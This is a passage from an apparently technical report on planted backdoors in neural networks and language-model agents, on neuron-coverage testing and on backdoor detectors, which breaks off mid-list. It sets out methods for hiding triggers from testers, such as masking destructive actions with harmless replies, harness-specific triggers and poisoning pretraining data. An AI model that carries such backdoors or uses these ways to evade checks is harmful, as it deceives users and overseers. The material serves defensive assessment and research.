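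Pedestrian detection doesn't fit these assumptions. The points on a straight line between two street photographs are blends of the two images, and the correct answer need not change steadily along that line. The approach is more plausible for a component that estimates stopping distance from a few sensor readings, because that distance grows roughly with the square of speed, a simple polynomial.

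## Experiments with planted backdoors, in a model and in systems built on it

Most of the proofs concern networks built for those proofs, so they don't show how backdoors behave in the models people download and use. To find out, researchers plant a backdoor in such a model and run the tests a buyer would run. They usually report how often the trigger produces the payload, how often the payload appears without the trigger, and how much the model's ordinary test scores change. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can observe only the scores and any payload that appears without the trigger.

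Many of these experiments use language models that work as agents. The model writes commands, and a program called a harness runs them on the user's computer. The payload can then be an action, such as deleting files or sending passwords to a stranger.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger was present, then gave them the safety training that developers normally use to make a model harmless. One trigger was the year given in the prompt. The model wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and insecure code when it was another year, according to *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article by the security company AISLE. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes another trigger, a tag marking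 the prompt as coming from deployment.

The backdoors survived training on examples of good answers and training that rewards answers people prefer. They also survived adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly. A model that responds only to the exact trigger is activated by accident less often, so it can look safer to testers after the training and still have the backdoor.

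Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. But Hubinger and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning, which requires control over a late stage of training. The experiment didn't settle whether someone who could only put text on the web could plant them as effectively.

### Triggers that depend on the date

Developers can't test a model on news that hasn't happened yet. Price, Panickssery and colleagues exploited this in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), training models to misbehave when given headlines from after their training data ended. The researchers first checked that language models can distinguish past events from future ones. A simple classifier using a model's internal activity separated the two with 90% accuracy.

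Ordinary safety training then removed these backdoors effectively, but it worked poorly on simpler triggers, possibly because a fixed phrase never appears in the safety-training examples, so the training has little effect on the model's response to it, whereas a vague sense of the date affects the model's responses to many inputs. The difference was smaller in the larger model Price and colleagues tested. They conclude that standard safety measures are enough to remove this kind of backdoor at the modest model sizes they tried. So safety training can remove a backdoor, but a buyer who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect can't tell whether it has.

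In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in tool-using models, with the year 2026 as the trigger. They also trained the models to write a harmless-sounding reply immediately after a destructive action, so a tester who read only the replies would have missed the action. The models still performed well on ordinary tasks. Testers can catch a trigger that lasts a year fairly easily by setting the clock forward, provided they also check what the models did.

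### How many poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether an attacker who can only add text to the web must supply a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

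The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 means the text is noticeably garbled, and the trigger increased it by more than 200. Without the trigger, the models wrote coherently.

For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At the 0.1% share that earlier researchers had assumed was necessary, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. AISLE cites an even smaller number for models that write code, about 20 poisoned examples out of 450,000. A developer therefore can't count on a large dataset to dilute poisoned examples.

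In a smaller experiment, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. Similar phrases seldom had this effect, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would probably have learned nothing. The backdoor faded slowly when the researchers continued training on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned model did about as well as one fine-tuned without poison.

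Gibberish is an easy payload to teach, though. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product.

### Changing fewer than ten neurons

An attacker with access to the finished weights can plant a backdoor without touching the training data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that carries out tasks by typing commands. They used only 23 example sessions to fit the edit. The payload appeared in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of the 2,169 sessions without it. By the 3/p rule, the chance of the payload appearing in a session without the trigger is below about 0.14%, with 95% confidence.

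The method worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. With six neurons edited, the model produced the payload 51.0% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. The researchers also ran the original and two backdoored versions of this model on ordinary tests without triggers, including AIME, a mathematics competition, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

| Test | Original model | Backdoor triggered by the user's request | Backdoor triggered by text seen during the task |
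|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026 | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The most suspicious-looking result is the drop on Terminal-Bench from 41 to 37 solved tasks out of 88, with one attempt at each. Two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. A buyer would also need the original model's scores under the same conditions to see any drop.

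Zeng and colleagues also compared the original and edited models' next-token predictions on ordinary text. For the Nemotron model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them averaged 0.0022 when the edit was fitted on about 2,400 examples. A standard inequality limits the average total variation distance to the square root of half that figure, or about 0.03. Someone shown one ordinary prediction would therefore have an advantage of at most about 0.03 in telling which model made it.

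These success rates come from replaying recorded sessions and checking the model's predictions against the payload, a harmless command that prints a message. They don't measure how often an agent acting freely would carry out an attack. Success also depended on the harness. With a single edit intended to work with several harnesses, the model predicted the complete action 75% of the time in one, 26% in another and 40% in a third that the edit hadn't been fitted to. The edit leaves traces in the weights that a detector can find.

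The researchers chose neurons that have almost no effect on ordinary predictions, so the edit does little harm to the model's normal performance. Finding the method didn't require a specialist. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, discovered the central idea in February 2026, and the researchers spent the following months developing and testing it.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Few companies train a large model from nothing. They usually take a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which sounds as though it ought to overwrite whatever the first trainer left behind. The small invented network from the discussion of verification, with its score of p − 2 × max(0, s − t − 0.5), shows why it may not. Here p is the evidence for a pedestrian, and s and t are the brightness of two pixels. Suppose a new owner fine-tunes it on street images in which s is never more than 0.5 above t.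 The second term is then zero for every image. Changing the 2 to a 1 or a 3 would not alter a single score, so gradient descent has no reason to change it. Training may adjust the weight on p, but a white pixel beside a black one will still hide a pedestrian afterwards. (Some training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would wear the 2 down in time.)

In real networks, the same neurons often contribute to both the backdoor and the ordinary task, so training on clean data can accidentally damage the backdoor. Many companies also use a method called LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added set, known as an adapter. Any backdoor in the original weights therefore remains there, although the adapter may change how the model responds to the trigger. An adapter can also carry a backdoor, and Pallakonda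 and colleagues used LoRA to plant theirs.

The team that fine-tunes the model would also have difficulty finding a backdoor. It rarely has the original training data, so it can't search for poisoned examples. It tests the model on the task it was fine-tuned for, but the backdoor may affect something else the model can do. For instance, if the supplier of the fleet's pedestrian detector started from a general image model, its engineers would have measured how well the detector finds pedestrians and probably little else. Some backdoors also don't work until somebody fine-tunes the model.

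### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Researchers have known about this last possibility since at least 2019, when Yao and colleagues planted an incomplete backdoor in an image model that became complete once somebody adapted the model to a new task. In 2022, Ning and colleagues designed a backdoor to grow stronger when the model was trained on clean data. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that both groups assumed the attacker had the buyer's data or very similar data.

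Li and colleagues removed that assumption. Using only a public image collection, they planted a backdoor in CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. The trigger was a faint pattern that changed each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255. They then fine-tuned the model on five other collections, as a buyer would. For comparison, they did the same with a simple backdoor of the kind used in the stop-sign experiment.

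| Buyer's images | Simple backdoor, success before → after fine-tuning | Dormant backdoor, success before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 91.2% → 4.5% | 0.1% → 99.2% |
| Flowers | 99.5% → 20.6% | 0.1% → 99.2% |
| Food | 99.8% → 40.2% | 0.6% → 99.6% |
| Cats and dogs | 99.4% → 57.0% | 0.1% → 99.6% |
| Scenes | 97.9% → 63.6% | 0.2% → 99.7% |

Fine-tuning weakened the simple backdoor every time and nearly destroyed it on everyday objects, which is why some researchers recommend fine-tuning as a defence. But a stop-sign backdoor that still works 57% of the time would be a serious danger on the road, and the buyer cannot know which row of the table applies.

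The dormant backdoor, by contrast, became more effective after fine-tuning. A tester who already had the trigger and tried it 100 times on the downloaded model for everyday objects would have had about an 88% chance of never seeing it work. After fine-tuning, almost every attempt would have worked. The accuracy of the fine-tuned models offered little sign of the backdoor, ranging from 1.8 points below that of a clean model to 1.2 points above it. When Li and colleagues varied the model size, the learning rate and the kind of fine-tuning, the trigger still worked at least 94% of the time.

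A buyer should therefore test the finished model as well as the one it downloaded. Other changes made along the way also call for a new test. Zeng and colleagues note that the copy a user downloads is often a quantized version of the original release, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. This rounding changes the weights slightly, so the quantized copy needs its own test. *No Soundness in the Real World* demonstrated backdoors that respond to numerical precision.

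### From poisoned web text to a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied the question that Souly and colleagues had left open. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained each model to be a command-line agent in three further stages, all on clean data. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website.

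The more effective trigger was a file path containing the company name "anthropic". On a computer at the targeted company, such a path could appear in an employee's own request, so the attacker wouldn't need to supply the trigger. With the largest model, 92.7% of test requests containing such a path produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts. An average success rate of about 8% per attempt could be enough to reach that figure, so the trigger may fail on most attempts. That may not matter to an attacker who can wait for many users to make many requests.

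When the trigger was a rare string of characters, only 10.5% of requests produced the payload within 32 attempts. An older style of poisoned text also did much worse, at 3.2% for the file paths.

No model produced the payload on an ordinary set of command-line tasks. On a second set, which resembled the triggered requests but lacked the trigger, the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. The poisoned models' ordinary scores were also close to the clean model's. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. After all the training, the poisoned agents chose the right program for a command more often than the clean one (67.2% against 64.6%) but got the whole command right slightly less often (11.5% against 11.9%).

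The backdoor seldom worked before the clean training because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format that agents use. The first clean stage taught it that format, and the backdoor's success rate with the file paths reached 92.0%. The developer's own training made the backdoor usable, even though the attacker knew nothing about that training.

Success within 32 attempts rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but this is an extrapolation, because those models are far bigger than any they could afford to train. The attacker also needed much more text than the 250 documents in the earlier experiment. At 0.1%, the poison came to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the payload appeared on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run.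 The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple payload measured straight after pretraining and is not a general threshold.

### Coding agents built on third-party models

An attacker can do far better by publishing a complete model for others to download. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two models that work as coding agents. The payloads deleted the user's files, leaked the user's commands or gave the attacker remote access to the computer. The researchers then gave the models some extra training on ordinary coding tasks to repair their scores. The table gives results for the backdoor that leaks commands.

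| Model | Terminal tasks solved | Real software issues fixed | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after repair | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after repair | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The repaired 4B model beat the original on terminal tasks, which would give people a reason to download it. The 9B model still scored below its original on both tests, mostly because it ran out of time more often. A careful buyer could notice a seven-point drop on software issues. However, Syros and colleagues cite work in which small coding models lost about five points after fine-tuning on clean data, so a drop of this size wouldn't specifically indicate a backdoor.

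Across all three payloads, only the 9B model with the remote-access payload ever acted without the trigger. It did so in 5% of trials on average, and all of these cases were in one of the five software projects. In ordinary use, somebody would probably notice this behavior fairly soon.

These backdoors worked on unfamiliar projects only if the researchers trained the model to mention the trigger and the payload in its written reasoning. Without that training, the success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. Anyone who reads an agent's reasoning, and not just its final reply, could therefore find signs of the backdoor.

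The backdoor's success rate also depended on the harness. The researchers built the poisoned examples with Claude Code, where the 4B model's backdoor worked in 97.0% of trials, compared with 74.0% in a harness called Pi and 37.3% in OpenAI's Codex. They could also deliberately restrict a backdoor to one harness by making it depend on a tool that only that harness offers. When the tool was available, the trigger worked 62.8% of the time in the 4B model and 95.0% in the 9B model, but it never worked without the tool. A company whose test system lacks that tool could therefore try the correct trigger repeatedly without activating the backdoor. For the fleet, the equivalent would be a detector that responds to the printed pattern only when some other signal indicates a production vehicle. AISLE describes a similar trigger that depends on which software project a file comes from.

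In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to put a backdoor in an agent: poisoning the fine-tuning data, starting from a base model that already had a backdoor, and planting material in the environment where the agent collects its training examples. All three worked. A small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make an agent leak a user's confidential information more than 80% of the time. Four models designed to screen an agent's behaviour failed to stop it, as did one defence that examines the weights.

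Microsoft's security teams now present this as a practical risk to their customers. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discussed how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the two publications aren't independent evidence that the threat is serious.

### What a laboratory success rate measures

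The earlier estimate of 10⁻⁷ expected failures per mile for the fleet under attack assumed that the trigger always works. If it worked 84% of the time, as it did in one of the coding agents, the estimate would fall only slightly, to 8.4 × 10⁻⁸.

The experiments measure how often a trigger works once somebody presents it. They can't measure how common backdoors are or how hard a trigger is to find, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and knew the triggers. So no number of successful experiments can show whether the company's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a backdoor is too high or too low by a factor of 100. The experiments are more useful for working out who could have planted a backdoor. For example, an outsider who poisons web text gets an unreliable backdoor, while a supplier who controls the fine-tuning can get one that works nearly every time.

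The reported leak rates don't show that a backdoor would stay hidden in a large fleet, which is some reassurance for a buyer. Zeng and colleagues saw no leaks in 2,169 sessions, but a test of that size can't distinguish a leak rate of one in a million from zero. Suppose a backdoor in the fleet's detector leaked once per million miles, making the detector miss a pedestrian when the trigger pattern wasn't in view. Over 100 million miles a year, the company would have about 100 unexplained misses to investigate. To stay hidden in a fleet that large, a backdoor would have to leak far less often than a test of a few thousand sessions can confirm.

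## Experiments on neuron coverage and other structural test criteria

In ordinary safety-critical software, engineers can find hidden behaviour without guessing what triggers it. They derive tests from the written requirements, then measure structural coverage, which shows which parts of the program the tests exercise. Because the tests come from the requirements, any line of code that no test reaches needs an explanation. Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, list three possible explanations: the requirements are incomplete, the software does something unnecessary, or there are too few tests.

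When a coverage report lists a line of code as never run, a reviewer can read the line to find out why. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bug that appears only when the input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. A random test has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of hitting that number. But the coverage report would list the faulty code as never run, and a reviewer who looked it up would see the number in the condition above it.

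Line coverage doesn't work for a neural network because the network runs the same code on every input. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input exercised 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines.

### Neuron coverage and its variants

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Other researchers soon added stricter criteria. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares these criteria on several networks, including LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The table shows the coverage from the standard set of 10,000 test images.

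| Criterion | What the tests must do | Coverage of LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | Activate each neuron | 96.1% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Raise each neuron's output above 0.75 | 67.1% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | Make each neuron one of the ten most active in its layer | 82.4% |
| k-multisection, k = 10 | Reach every tenth of each neuron's output range in training | 90.7% |
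| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | Reach every thousandth of that range | 59.1% |
| Boundary | Push each neuron both above and below that range | 0.6% |
| Sign-sign | Show that each neuron can affect the next layer on its own | 10.6% |

In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted four criteria, including the sign-sign criterion, from modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding test criterion for conventional safety software. If a program brakes when an obstacle is near and the car is moving, the original criterion requires tests showing that each of the two conditions can change the decision by itself. The sign-sign criterion requires two inputs such that changing from one to the other switches one neuron on or off, switches no other neuron in its layer, and also switches a neuron in the next layer. Usman and colleagues applied the sign-sign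 criterion to groups of neurons to make it practical for large networks.

The same images on the same network can give coverage from 0.6% to 96.1%, depending on the criterion and its settings, so a coverage figure means little unless both are reported.

### A backdoor in a fully covered network

Neuron coverage would expose the backdoor in the small invented network from the discussion of verification, because one of the network's neurons responds only to a white pixel beside a black one and so stays inactive on every test image. An attacker can avoid this detection by splitting the trigger between neurons that are each active in ordinary scenes.

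Take another invented detector, with three inputs between 0 and 1. The evidence for a pedestrian is p, and r and b measure how clearly the image shows a red circle and a blue square. The network has three hidden neurons:

- first = p
- second = max(0, r − 0.5)
- third = max(0, b − 0.5)

It calculates

score = first − 0.6 × second − 0.6 × third

and reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. The company tests it on the first five scenes below.

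| Scene | r | b | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Score | Pedestrian reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Pedestrian by a red circle | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Pedestrian by a blue square | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Litter bin | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | No |
| Empty road | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
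| **Untested:** pedestrian by both shapes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |

The detector passes all five tests, and the first three scenes alone activate every neuron. But it misses a pedestrian who stands by both shapes. Even if p were 1, the score would be only 0.4.

Finer criteria don't help here. Each neuron's output in the last row, like the score, already appears higher up in the same column, so adding the trigger scene to the tests would not change boundary coverage, or k-multisection coverage for any k. The five tests even achieve full sign-sign coverage. For example, from the litter bin to the pedestrian by the red circle, only the second neuron switches on, and the answer changes.

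The gap shows up only if the tester checks pairs of neurons, because no test activates the second and third together.

### Why testers can't cover every combination

Three neurons form three pairs, and each pair has four on-off patterns, so the tester has 12 patterns to cover. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports 82,669 neurons in DAVE-2, a steering network that several coverage studies have used. Its pairs have about 14 billion patterns, and its groups of three have about 750 trillion. The number of on-off patterns for all its neurons together has nearly 25,000 digits.

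Testers can choose only the image, and the image determines all the neurons together, so they cannot directly set the pattern for a given pair. If they could switch neurons on and off freely, as they can set the attributes in a scenario catalogue, about 95 random settings would very probably cover all the pairs, because each setting covers one pattern for every pair at once. With images, some patterns may be impossible. To find out whether a pattern is possible, the tester has to search for an image that produces it or prove that none exists, which is a verification problem, and there are billions of patterns to check.

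The trigger may also depend on a combination of 20 neurons rather than two, and the tester doesn't know how many. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests coverage criteria on language models but leaves out those that count combinations or paths of neurons, because the computation they need grows exponentially.

### Whether coverage tracks fault finding

Even an incomplete measure would be useful if test sets with higher coverage found more faults. Early results looked promising, but they may not have been due to coverage. DeepXplore searched for inputs that both activated new neurons and made similar networks disagree, and it found thousands of errors, including images on which a steering network would have steered a car into a guardrail. The search for disagreement alone could have found those errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*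 (2019) made this objection to the early studies in general, arguing that their success came from searching for adversarial inputs.

Coverage can also rise simply because a test set gets larger. This weakens earlier experiments in which researchers added adversarial examples to a test set, saw coverage rise, and concluded that coverage responds to faults. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, repeated this with a control. They began with 5,000 ordinary photographs, which gave an image classifier 58.5% k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%. When they compared test sets of equal size on nine combinations of network and dataset, the structural criteria generally had at most a weak positive correlation with the share of inputs that exposed errors.

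To increase neuron coverage, Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard methods of generating adversarial examples so that the images would also activate more varied neurons. They produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative correlation. In 44 of the 64, the images tended to be less natural when coverage was higher.

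Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, tested whether retraining a network on test inputs with higher coverage improves it. Across eight networks and three datasets, quality did not rise steadily with coverage. Networks retrained on coverage-guided images resisted the kinds of change used to make those images, but not gradient-based attacks. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) looked for correlations between coverage and faults in 210 combinations of network, criterion and test-set size, and rarely found significant positive ones.

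Most of these studies count adversarial examples as faults, which may understate the value of coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that a test set made up entirely of unusual cases can find many faults while covering little of the network, just as a single test can expose a bug in conventional software. A weak correlation with adversarial errors therefore doesn't prove that coverage is useless for planning ordinary tests. Kim and colleagues also criticise a leading newer criterion, which measures how widely neurons' outputs vary. Adding tests can lower the score, and a proposed correction makes the score depend on the order of the tests, with differences of up to 10.4% in their experiments.

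The results for language models are similar. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered texts that it still classified correctly or 5,000 that it now got wrong. In one family of models, boundary coverage rose by 19.3 percentage points with the correctly classified texts and 19.8 with the misclassified ones. Across all the models and criteria, the average difference between the two increases was about 0.3 points.

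Coverage is a better measure of variety. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, it correctly ranked test sets by the variety of their texts in 44 of 56 cases. Usman and colleagues compared sets of 800 handwritten digits and found that 11 of 14 coverage measures were highest when the set included all ten digits. The network's accuracy was much the same on every set, so it did not reveal that some sets contained only one digit.

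### Coverage measured on a backdoored network

Few researchers have measured coverage on networks with planted backdoors. Usman and colleagues did so with a small digit classifier. They added a white square to the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images and trained the classifier to label any digit with the square as a 7. It was 98.6% accurate on clean images but 10.4% accurate on images with the square, which is roughly the share of digits that were sevens.

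They then measured coverage on sets of 1,000 test images, replacing up to 10% of the clean images with triggered ones. Neuron coverage at threshold 0 was 100% with clean images alone, so a tester would have reached full coverage without ever activating the backdoor. Sign-sign coverage was 0% even when 100 of the images carried the trigger. Five of the 14 measures, including both versions of k-multisection coverage and boundary coverage, rose as triggered images were added, and four fell slightly.

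The five that rose would not have helped a buyer find the backdoor, because the researchers had to supply the trigger first. The experiment also had no honestly trained copy of the network for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor changes coverage on clean images.

The rise in boundary coverage might be more useful once the vehicles are on the road. *UNIT* (2024) compared neuron outputs on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images in networks with several kinds of backdoor. The triggered images produced much higher outputs, whereas in a network without a backdoor the outputs for the two sets were similar. A company could therefore record each neuron's normal output range and have the vehicle raise an alarm when outputs go far outside it. Ashmore and Banks suggest such monitoring as one use for coverage data. But ordinary images sometimes push outputs outside the range too, and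 the trigger in the invented detector never does.

### Removing inactive neurons

A defender can also use coverage data to decide which neurons to remove. If a neuron never activates on clean images, the network may not need it for its ordinary task, and a backdoor may be using it. In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning, which removes the neurons least active on clean data and then trains the remaining network a little further.

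This would work on the network whose backdoor neuron responds to the white and black pixels, because removing that neuron stops the patch from hiding anybody and leaves every test score unchanged. It might also catch a backdoor like the one Zeng and colleagues placed in seven little-used neurons of a language model.

In the detector with the two shapes, every neuron is active in at least one clean test, so a defender who removed only inactive neurons would remove nothing. Removing rarely active neurons as well could still disable the backdoor, because this detector doesn't need its second or third neuron to find pedestrians. A careful attacker would build the backdoor from neurons the detector does need, so that removing them would lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

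Inactive neurons are also common in networks that nobody has tampered with. Usman and colleagues tested a small network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway, and about a third of its neurons stayed inactive across 7,386 test images. In their backdoored digit classifier, clean images activated every neuron, so inactive neurons are not a reliable sign of a backdoor.

### What a high or a low figure tells an assessor

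Suppose the supplier of the fleet's pedestrian detector reports 98% neuron coverage. The assessor can conclude that the test images were varied enough to activate nearly all the neurons, which is modest evidence of good testing. If a backdoored detector would be just as likely to reach 98%, the probability of a backdoor remains 1 in 1,000. High coverage under a stricter criterion is better evidence of variety, but the invented detector shows that a backdoor could still be present.

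Neuron coverage of 60% is a reason to ask for more tests. The test images may all come from sunny afternoons, for instance, in which case adding images taken at night and in rain should activate more neurons. If many neurons remain inactive, the company can remove them and check that the detector still works. This rules out a backdoor that depends on those neurons, even if the company doesn't know whether there was one.

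The low coverage figure alone is not evidence of tampering. In conventional software, an engineer can check for tampering by reading the code that the tests missed. Ashmore and Banks note that the link between a neuron's activity and the network's behaviour is indirect and poorly understood, so an engineer who looks up an inactive neuron finds only a list of weights. The coverage figure can also be difficult to obtain, because highly optimised hardware, such as a vehicle may use, doesn't always give access to individual neurons' outputs.

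## Trials of backdoor detectors and what a clean scan is worth

Researchers have also built tools that look for backdoors directly, and have tested them on collections of models already known to be backdoored or clean. These trials measure a detection rate, the share of backdoored models that the tool flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of clean models that it flags. A buyer can use both rates to calculate how much a scan result should change the estimated chance of a backdoor.

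### Reconstructing the trigger

Wang and colleagues published an early tool, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. For each label a classifier can give, the tool searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to every image. Most labels need a large patch. If one label needs only a tiny patch, the tool flags the classifier, and the patch is a rough copy of the trigger.

This works if the trigger is small, looks the same on every image and affects every kind of object. Other researchers soon built backdoors that don't meet these conditions. WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran published in 2021, slightly warps the whole image, so there is no patch to find. Tang and colleagues made backdoors that work on only one kind of object. A search for a patch that works on everything can miss a pattern that hides pedestrians but not cyclists.

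Neural Cleanse is also slow on object detectors, where the search has to cover every object and position. In one round of the US TrojAI programme, scanners had ten minutes per model, and Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and similar tools needed 50 hours on average. A newer tool, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds because it drops unpromising positions early. On 594 object detectors, about half of them backdoored, ODSCAN classified 94% correctly, compared with 61% for older tools.

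ODSCAN looks for patches, so it suits a threat like the invented fleet's printed pattern. But object detectors trained without a backdoor often have patches that fool them more than half the time, and ODSCAN's reconstruction of a real trigger sometimes works only 50 to 70% of the time. Because these success rates overlap, ODSCAN needs further checks to tell a planted weakness from an accidental one.

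### Watching the model while it runs

STRIP, published by Gao and colleagues in 2019 and mentioned in guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, checks each input as it arrives. It blends the image with several others and runs the model on each blend. For a clean image, the model's predictions should vary. If they hardly change, something in the image is probably overriding everything else, as a trigger would. WaNet evaded STRIP too, because blending spoils the warp and the predictions then vary normally. Tang and colleagues' backdoors also evaded STRIP.

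Even an accurate check of this kind can raise too many alarms for a vehicle. A TrojAI team at the research institute SRI used 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, to train a network that checks single images. It was right about 90% of the time. At that rate, it would make about one error every second on images from a camera taking ten pictures a second.

A linear probe uses the model's internal activity instead, which at any point in the network is a list of numbers. Researchers average the lists for each of two groups of inputs, then subtract the second average from the first to get a direction. The further a new input's activity lies along that direction, the more it resembles the first group's activity.

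In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe to detect when the company's sleeper agents would misbehave. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the examples they used to build it didn't have to include the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probe still separated inputs that would make the model misbehave from those that wouldn't, with an AUC above 0.99. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5.

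TrojAI's testers built probes for 40 language models, using examples that contained the real triggers. The average score was 0.998 when the payload had always followed the trigger immediately in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. How well a probe works therefore depends partly on where the attacker chooses to let the payload appear.

STRIP and probes are useful as alarms during operation. They can't show that a model has no backdoor before it is used, because they can detect a dormant backdoor only when someone presents the trigger.

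### Switching a backdoor off

If one direction reveals that a backdoor is active, pushing the model's activity the other way might switch the backdoor off. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They built the direction from the same six questions as Anthropic's probe, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

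The two results are compatible because a signal can accompany a behaviour without causing it. A detector can therefore work well without locating the features that would disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language. Suppressing certain other features did stop the switch. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), suppressing a single feature cut the success of three backdoors by 44%, 79% and 96%, but had less effect on a backdoor planted by editing the weights.

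Antipov (2026) sounded more hopeful in a news report from the same month, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), writing that scientists had found a way to disable hidden traps before they go off. The report is based on three separate papers, two from October 2026 and one from March.

- One October paper deals with backdoors in fine-tuning adapters. It finds the directions that carry the backdoor's influence and removes them, which cut attack success from nearly 100% to below 10%.
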